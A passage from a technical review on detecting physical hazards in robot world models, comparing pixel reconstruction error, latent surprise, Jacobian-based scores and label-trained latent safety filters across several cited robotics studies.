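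The researchers used pixel error for an agent with one camera. DreamerV3 encoded each frame and rebuilt it without using its memory of earlier frames, and the error was the average absolute difference between the original frame and the rebuilt one. The threshold was five standard deviations from the average error in normal driving. If a frame failed this check, the program tried a denoised version, and if that failed too, the agent ignored the frame and acted on the model's forecast. In a four-lane driving task, this method scored better than the unmodified agent, a standard noise filter and a more robust version of the model for every type of noise tested.

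Cosmos predicts whole video frames, so its score was the mean squared difference between one frame and the next frame it generated. The researchers corrupted 75% of the input in a single video of a robot arm pouring a drink, then rated the video that Cosmos produced on a scale combining eight measures, such as sharpness and smooth motion:

| Corruption | Quality without rejection | Quality with rejection |
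|---|---|---|
| Random shifts in brightness and contrast | 0.719 | 0.812 |
| Glare | 0.726 | 0.809 |
| Random pixel noise | 0.767 | 0.810 |
| Colour fringes | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Blocked regions | 0.787 | 0.810 |
| Average | 0.755 | 0.810 |

These results support pixel error as a test for badly damaged images. Most of the corruptions affected the whole frame, which is the easiest case for an average over all pixels. None of the tests measured how often the score detected a small hazard.

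The response also assumes that a surprising image is faulty. A child running into the road is surprising, and a car that rejected those frames would keep driving according to its forecast of an empty road. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* proposes combining rejection with a cautious manoeuvre such as pulling over. In one test with an unfamiliar event on the road, it reports a failure rate of 100% without any response, 63% with a prescribed manoeuvre alone, and 8% with both the manoeuvre and rejection. Because the experiment prescribed the manoeuvre, it shows that rejection helped the car carry it out more reliably, but it does not show that the car would have detected the danger from pixel error.

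### Anomalies that are easy to redraw

Pixel error can also fail to reveal an anomaly that is fully visible in the image. An autoencoder trained on normal images may reconstruct abnormal ones just as accurately, which keeps the error low.

In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that a linear autoencoder can give zero error to inputs arbitrarily far from its training data. For example, suppose two sensors always show equal readings between 0 and 1. An autoencoder can store their average and output it twice. Readings of 0.4 and 0.6 then give a mean squared error of 0.01, but readings of 50 and 50 give zero. Bouman and Heskes found similar regions of near-perfect reconstruction in small non-linear networks, and they warn against relying on autoencoders to detect anomalies where safety is at stake.

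When normal data fall into several groups, reconstruction error can also miss anomalies that combine features of those groups. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) call this join blindness in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* Suppose the recordings include dim corridors and corridors with a trolley in the doorway, but never both together. A linear model that can reconstruct each change separately can also reconstruct the combination, so a trolley in a dim doorway produces no error. The same thing happened with handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained only on 4s, 5s and 7s reconstructed the digit 1 accurately but gave a large error on the digit 8.

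Yamaç and colleagues also trained models on sharp photographs and tested whether reconstruction error could identify degraded ones. The score in the table is the AUC, for which 0.5 is a guess:

| Degradation | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Push-and-pull training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.568 | 0.133 | 0.889 |
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.791 | 0.946 |
| Underwater | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.967 |
| All 16 settings, including noise | 0.504 | 0.452 | 0.929 |

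The ordinary autoencoder reconstructed almost everything well, whether sharp or blurred. The variational autoencoder, whose latent states contain random noise during training, lost fine detail and so reconstructed smooth images more accurately. Its squared error on the most blurred images was about a ninth of its error on sharp ones. Reversing the score would allow it to detect blur, but it would no longer detect rain. A film of water might likewise make a floor easier to reconstruct by smoothing its texture.

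Shrinking the latent state does not reliably help. *Noise & pattern* (2025) points out that a tighter bottleneck leaves the training objective unchanged, so it still rewards accurate copies of any input, normal or not. If the latent state is too small, the model also loses normal variation and raises false alarms.

Push-and-pull training addresses the objective directly by showing the model artificially damaged images, rewarding reconstructions close to the undamaged originals and penalising those too close to the damaged versions. The training damage included blur, noise and compression, and the gains extended to rain and underwater scenes, although training included neither. However, the mathematical guarantee covers only the kinds of damage used in training, and the tests involved changes to whole images rather than to small areas, such as a wet patch in one corner.

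A model that forecasts the next frame can't copy that frame, because it hasn't received it yet. But the wet stretch may change only a few distant pixels when it first appears, and once it is in view, the forecast can repeat the gloss from earlier frames. VideoMAEv2's pixel-based surprise was also close to chance on IntPhys.

### Scores from the encoder's sensitivity

Another proposal is to measure how strongly the encoder's output would respond to tiny changes in the current image. This requires neither a decoder nor a second model. Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian Embeddings* that this sensitivity shows how common such an image was in training.

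The penalty against collapse forces latent states into a fixed distribution. To match it, the encoder has to stretch regions where training images are dense and squeeze regions where they are sparse. Suppose an image were a single brightness value, with 90% of the training images between 0.4 and 0.6 and the rest spread evenly over the remaining values from 0 to 1. To spread its outputs evenly between 0 and 1, the encoder needs a slope equal to the density of the data, which is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in the common range and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 elsewhere.

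With many pixels and many latent coordinates, the matrix of slopes $J_f(x)$, called the Jacobian, takes the place of the single slope. Its singular values $\sigma_k$ are the factors by which the encoder stretches small changes in different directions, and

$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x) = \sum_k \log \sigma_k\bigl(J_f(x)\bigr).$$

A low score indicates an unusual image. On artificial data with a known distribution, the score's correlation with the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. With several large pretrained encoders, images of galaxies scored much lower than everyday photographs from ImageNet.

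JEPA-SCORE does not depend on the latent state alone, because the encoder's slope can differ between two images with the same latent state. It therefore falls outside the impossibility result in *Latent Safety Filters*, which covers monitors that use only latent states and actions. This is of limited use, however. Balestriero and colleagues prove that the encoder learns the density only up to a rescaling within each fibre, the set of inputs that share a latent state. The encoder can raise the apparent density of some inputs on a fibre and lower that of others, as long as the total stays the same.

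Suppose $p$ is the robot's position and $g$ is the floor's gloss, with $g = 0$ for dry and $g = 1$ for wet. If the encoder computes $f = p$, gloss affects neither the latent state nor the slopes, and JEPA-SCORE is the same for wet and dry floors. If it computes $f = p(1+g)$, both floors have a latent state of 0 at $p = 0$, but the slope is 1 on the dry floor and 2 on the wet one. The score is then 0 for dry and 0.69 for wet. This separates the floors, but the higher score marks the wet floor as more common, and the training objective does not rule this out.

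Even an accurate density estimate would be an imperfect way to detect faults. In one ImageNet class of birds, flying birds scored as common and seated ones as unusual, though neither pose is a fault. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good anomaly detection. *LeCellModel* (2026) applies JEPA-SCORE to single-cell measurements and treats it only as a relative score because such data don't meet the theory's assumptions.

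The calculation also requires a lot of compute. For LeWM, the Jacobian has 192 rows and 150,528 columns, or about 29 million slopes for every frame. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) describes the exact score as impractical inside procedures that compute it many times, and a robot would have to compute it several times a second.

### Combining a pixel alarm with a latent one

Pixel error and latent surprise miss different things, so an operator might run both. The rule for combining them matters more than it may seem. Suppose each alarm sounds on 5% of normal runs, and the two are independent. The encoder has dropped wet floors completely, so the latent alarm catches them only by chance, while the pixel alarm catches 60%:

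| The robot stops if | Normal runs with a false alarm | Wet floors caught |
|---|---|---|
| The latent alarm sounds | 5% | 5% |
| The pixel alarm sounds | 5% | 60% |
| Either alarm sounds | 9.75% | 62% |
| Both alarms sound | 0.25% | 3% |

Requiring both alarms to fire nearly eliminates false alarms, but the system then misses what the encoder discards, even when the pixel alarm catches it. Accepting either alarm almost doubles the false alarms and adds just 2 points to wet-floor detection. That rule is worthwhile only because of other hazards, such as a distant trolley that jumps a short way, which may change few pixels but move the latent state a long way.

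Real scores are rarely independent, since a crowded scene is hard to predict in both spaces. Whatever the correlation, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 10% when either score can trigger an alarm. An operator who wants a rate of at most 5% can set each alarm's threshold to give 2.5% false alarms, or combine the scores and set one threshold from normal runs, which accounts for the correlation.

Adding the two scores is a compromise between the rules. Suppose the scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, so their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$. If a hazard raises both scores by 2, the sum rises by 4, and the hazard stands out by 2.8 standard deviations instead of 2. But if a hazard raises only pixel error, by 3, it stands out by 2.1 standard deviations in the sum instead of 3, because the latent score adds only noise.

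Some studies of other detectors support combining signals. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) combines a score based on the geometry of a network's features with one based on its class predictions. The combination beat either score alone because some simple anomalies lie along the same directions as normal data. *DUO* (2026) obtains two scores from one diffusion model, a reconstruction error and a measure of the model's uncertainty about the clean image. It gives theoretical conditions under which the uncertainty score ranks abnormal images above normal ones, even though the reconstruction score may not. Neither study combines pixel error with a JEPA's prediction error in latent space.

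The latent half can also raise false alarms. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) used a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder and a trained predictor to pick out driving clips that deserved attention. Average precision was 0.89 when the test mixed several datasets, but 0.29, near chance, when all the clips came from one. The score mostly detected whether footage came from an unfamiliar dataset, which it did with an AUC of 0.965. Moving a robot to a new hospital could set off such an alarm in every corridor, and might set off a pixel alarm too.

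A wet floor produces high pixel error and low latent surprise. Moving leaves do too, because the encoder discards the details of both, and the two scores can't distinguish them, even together. An operator could make the robot slow down for this combination and stop only when latent surprise is high. That would suit a wet corridor, but on a windy day the robot would cross the whole courtyard slowly.

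## Do safety labels and extra sensors fill the gap?

Neither pixel error nor latent surprise distinguishes a wet floor from moving leaves, because neither score contains information about which changes are dangerous. People can supply that information by labelling recordings as safe or unsafe. A latent safety filter uses such labels to check each action before the robot takes it, and replaces those that would lead to harm.

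### How a latent safety filter works

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built such a filter to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. They started with a world model and a failure classifier. People marked the recorded frames in which sweets had already spilled, and the classifier, a small network, learned to give the latent states of those frames a negative score $\ell(z)$ and the others a positive one. Its loss averages the errors on safe and unsafe frames separately and adds the two averages. A failure that appears in one frame in 1,000 therefore carries as much weight as the other 999 frames together, whereas it would contribute very little to an ordinary prediction loss.

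The classifier alone would react only once the sweets were on the table. A value function looks further ahead:

$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Bigr\},$$

where $z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. $V(z)$ is the lowest classifier score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the corridor robot is rolling towards a staircase, and the score is 1 on the floor and −1 on the stairs. Two metres away, braking still stops the robot in time, so $V$ is 1. Half a metre away at full speed, every action ends on the stairs, so $V$ is already −1 although the classifier still gives a score of 1.

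Nakamura and colleagues approximated this function with reinforcement learning inside the world model's forecasts, so training didn't require the real robot to spill more sweets. This training also produced a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest predicted value. During operation, the filter predicts where a proposed action would lead. If the value there is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

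In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one unsafe run, the classifier detected failure at step 28, after the neighbouring blocks had fallen over. The value function detected it at step 14, when they began to tip.

On the real arm, a policy that lifted the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four, losing only one sweet in three of those. The filter also worked with bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of stiffer M&M's bag. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder encoded the bags as similar while the predictor had never learned how stiff ones move. They acknowledge that the filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data has to include some failures.

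### Treating uncertainty as a failure

A world model can also forecast a safe outcome for a dangerous action absent from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car headed into a forbidden area that the training data did not include, and the model forecast that the car would jump out of the area to a safe position. A value function trained on such forecasts would rate the approach as harmless.

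Their filter, UNISafe, therefore treats high uncertainty as another kind of failure. Several small networks each predict a probability distribution $p_k$ over the next latent state, and the uncertainty is

$$u = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Bigr) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k),$$

where $H$ is a measure of entropy. If an outcome is random but familiar, all the networks predict the same wide distribution and the two terms cancel. If the networks disagree because they lack data, $u$ is large. The researchers set a threshold $\epsilon$ from held-out recordings and replaced the classifier's score with the smaller of $\ell(z)$ and $\kappa(\epsilon - u)$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The value function then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

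They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack, from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Failure labels only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Uncertainty only, trained on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Labels and uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The combined filter halved the failures but overrode 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for the labels-only filter. The researchers also used a real robot arm to replay 50 Jenga action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the combined filter and in 82% with the labels-only filter.

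Adding uncertainty to the safety filter helps most when labelled failures are scarce. In a driving simulation with 1,000 careful runs and 10 random ones, it raised the balanced accuracy of the filter's safety judgments from 79% to 93%. With 500 random runs, the filter reached 97% with or without uncertainty.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on an unlabelled hazard. The car had never entered the failure region during training, yet UNISafe identified the unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 94%. However, the car's position defined this region, and the encoder kept that position. If wet and dry floors share a latent state, all the networks receive a familiar input on the wet floor, and nothing in that input would make their predictions disagree. The predictions can agree even when a hazard has visible effects, as they did in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, where the car crashed with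 UNISafe as its filter.

### Heat that the camera does not show

Safety labels cannot make a camera record temperature. Kim and colleagues distinguish two gaps in a robot's observations. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the robot is violating a safety constraint now. In a prediction gap, they show a failure once it has happened but not whether it is about to happen.

In the experiment on the estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. One world model received colour images, and another also received images from a thermal camera. The researchers labelled failures automatically from the thermal images. In the experiment on the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, and had to avoid spilling more than five grains. The extra sensor was a touch sensor on the gripper's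 finger.

To measure an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the safety label $Y$ from the encoded observation $X$. If $C$ is the classifier's average cross-entropy, a penalty for confident mistakes, then

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} \ge \frac{H(Y) - C}{H(Y)}.$$

The right-hand side estimates the share of the uncertainty about safety that the observation removes:

| Input | Wax: uncertainty removed | Wax: accuracy | Rice: uncertainty removed | Rice: accuracy |
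|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 22% | 87.0% | 96% | 99.4% |
| Extra sensor | 80% | 96.9% | 22% | 83.8% |
| Both | 85% | 97.9% | 97% | 99.5% |

Accuracy with the colour camera is 87%, but most frames are safe, so a classifier can score well by nearly always answering "safe". The average of its accuracy on safe frames and its accuracy on unsafe frames is only 63%. For the rice, the colour camera scores almost perfectly because a spill is easy to see once it has happened, so this measure does not show the prediction gap.

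A second diagnostic gives the world model three time steps of observations, has it forecast 16 more, and checks whether the classifier labels the forecasts correctly. With wax, the F1 score was 0.899 for the colour-only model and 0.986 for the model that also used thermal images. With rice, adding touch again made little difference to the score (0.988 without it, 0.991 with it), but when the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right 75% of the time.

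The problem was clearer in a test on the real robot. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake once. The high average in the forecasting test probably reflects the many stretches of recording in which the outcome was obvious.

### What the extra sensors improved

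The safety filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had the thermal camera, and in 15% of trials when it had only colour images. The colour-only filter intervened, but its fallback policy usually left the pan on the hotplate.

In a simulated version, a vehicle sits on a hot area, and its burns become visible in the colour image only after it leaves. The colour-only filter learned to keep the vehicle there, where no damage was visible, while the vehicle overheated. With thermal images, the filter drove the vehicle out in time.

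Kim and colleagues also tried using the thermal camera only during training. This world model received colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and thermal ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, even though the encoded images still removed only 15% of the uncertainty about safety. The model had apparently learned that lifting reduces the risk of overheating but could not infer how hot the pan was, so the filter had to intervene early. It did so at an average thermal brightness of 0.52 (roughly 67 °C), compared with 0.70 (roughly 71 °C) for the filter with a working thermal camera. The failure threshold was 0.75. The timing of its interventions also varied much more.

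For the rice, the researchers left the world models unchanged and set stricter thresholds. They used 50 recorded spills to choose thresholds that should let through about 12% of spill-causing action sequences. The colour-only filter had to reject any sequence with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the threshold for the filter with touch was 24%.

| Filter | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
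|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

The two filters allowed the same number of spills, but the colour-only filter did so by rejecting most pours, whether or not the bottle contained rice. Adding touch sensing therefore made the robot more useful at the same level of risk.

Each task isolates one hidden quantity under controlled conditions. The wax models learned by reconstructing images, and the rice models used a frozen image encoder, so neither study shows what a JEPA trained from scratch would keep from a thermal or touch sensor.

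### Where to put the labels

Labels can also help when the camera records a hazard but the encoder discards it. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use labels in the simulated maze from their block experiment, where the world model's latent state had lost a clearly visible block.

One design leaves the world model unchanged and trains a classifier on its latent state. Another adds the safety labels to the world model's training loss, so the planner and the filter share a latent state shaped by both the labels and the original loss. The third trains a separate encoder on the labels alone and uses it only for the filter.

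To compare the latent states before building filters, the researchers sorted them into 100 groups of similar states and sorted the actions into nine groups. Each pairing of a state group with an action group is a cell. If a cell contains 40 safe pushes and one that causes a collision, a filter that makes one decision per cell can reject the collision only by rejecting all 41. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that fall in such mixed cells. It is the smallest share of safe actions that this kind of filter can reject while also rejecting every recorded hazard.

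The working filters use classifiers that can also make distinctions within a cell. The researchers calibrated each to accept about 2% of hazardous actions:

| Result | World model unchanged | Labels added to its training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
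| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in contact with a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in contact with the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate encoder therefore prevented most collisions without reducing goals reached. Its filter allowed more wall contacts than the other filters, perhaps because it let the ball keep moving more often.

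Adding labels to the world model's training had surprisingly little effect. The researchers tried only one weight for the label loss, and a larger one might have preserved more information about the block. The designs also differed in other ways, since the separate encoder used a different type of network, produced 20 numbers instead of 192, and learned to predict braking time as well as safety. The comparison covers one maze, with one training run for each of the other two designs.

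The refusal rates depend on how easily the classifier can use its input, as well as on what information the input contains. When the same small classifier received the exact state from the simulator, including the block's position, it refused 26% of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder. At a looser setting that accepted about 20% of hazards, all three designs refused only about 4% of safe actions.

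### Hazards that nobody has labelled

A separate safety encoder learns to keep the details that help predict its labels. If the labels cover collisions but no recording contains a wet floor, training does not reward it for encoding the gloss of one. It may be less likely than the world model's encoder to keep an unlisted hazard, because it does not have to predict the rest of the scene. Safety labels therefore require someone to list hazards in advance, which prediction error seemed to make unnecessary.

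Labels can describe outcomes instead of causes. In the maze, a label records any contact with a wall or block, so nobody has to mark the block itself as dangerous. Similarly, someone could label every time a robot loses its footing, whether the cause is water, oil or a loose cable. The encoder can then learn visible signs of all three causes without anyone listing them, but only if the recordings include them.

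Labels can also describe whole families of constraints. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single filter to accept a written constraint along with the camera images. Its encoder comes from a large robot model already trained on images and language, so it might recognise objects not mentioned in the safety training. They found that the filter transferred partially to unseen constraints, but only within the kinds they tested, and someone still has to write each constraint.

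*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify a hazard with a picture while the robot is operating. Its filter compares the current latent state with the picture's encoding. When the researchers replayed a run in which a real arm swept sweets across a table, the filter recognised that an area between two training regions was unsafe, which none of three fixed filters did. The picture had to resemble images from the world model's training, and the method needed detailed labels of object positions. Without those labels, similarity in the raw latent space was a poor guide to danger. In a driving simulation, it gave a false-positive rate of 48%, compared with 8% when a small network trained with labels adjusted the similarity measure.

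General-purpose sensors could also detect hazards that nobody has labelled. A thermal camera could reveal a smouldering bin as well as an overheated pan, and a touch sensor could reveal many kinds of unexpected weight. But Kim and colleagues trained and tested their sensors on one labelled failure each. To react to a hot bin without a label for it, the robot would need a surprise score or a fixed temperature limit, and they tested neither. A learned encoder could also discard the new sensor's readings, or keep them and discard other information instead, as Levy and colleagues warn.

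The strongest evidence for combining labels with prediction error comes from Cao and Bansal. Their training labels marked collisions with obstacles but not slippery ground, which never appeared in the recordings. The filter learned from the labels which outcome to avoid, and prediction error made it more cautious on slippery ground. The filter considers all latent states within a certain distance of the forecast, and it increases that distance when recent errors exceed the current distance more often than a chosen rate. A cap on the distance limits how cautious the filter can become.

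They prove a limit on how often the error exceeds this distance, but not on how often the car crashes. The proof assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. On the wet corridor floor, the method could make the robot more cautious only after the first slip.
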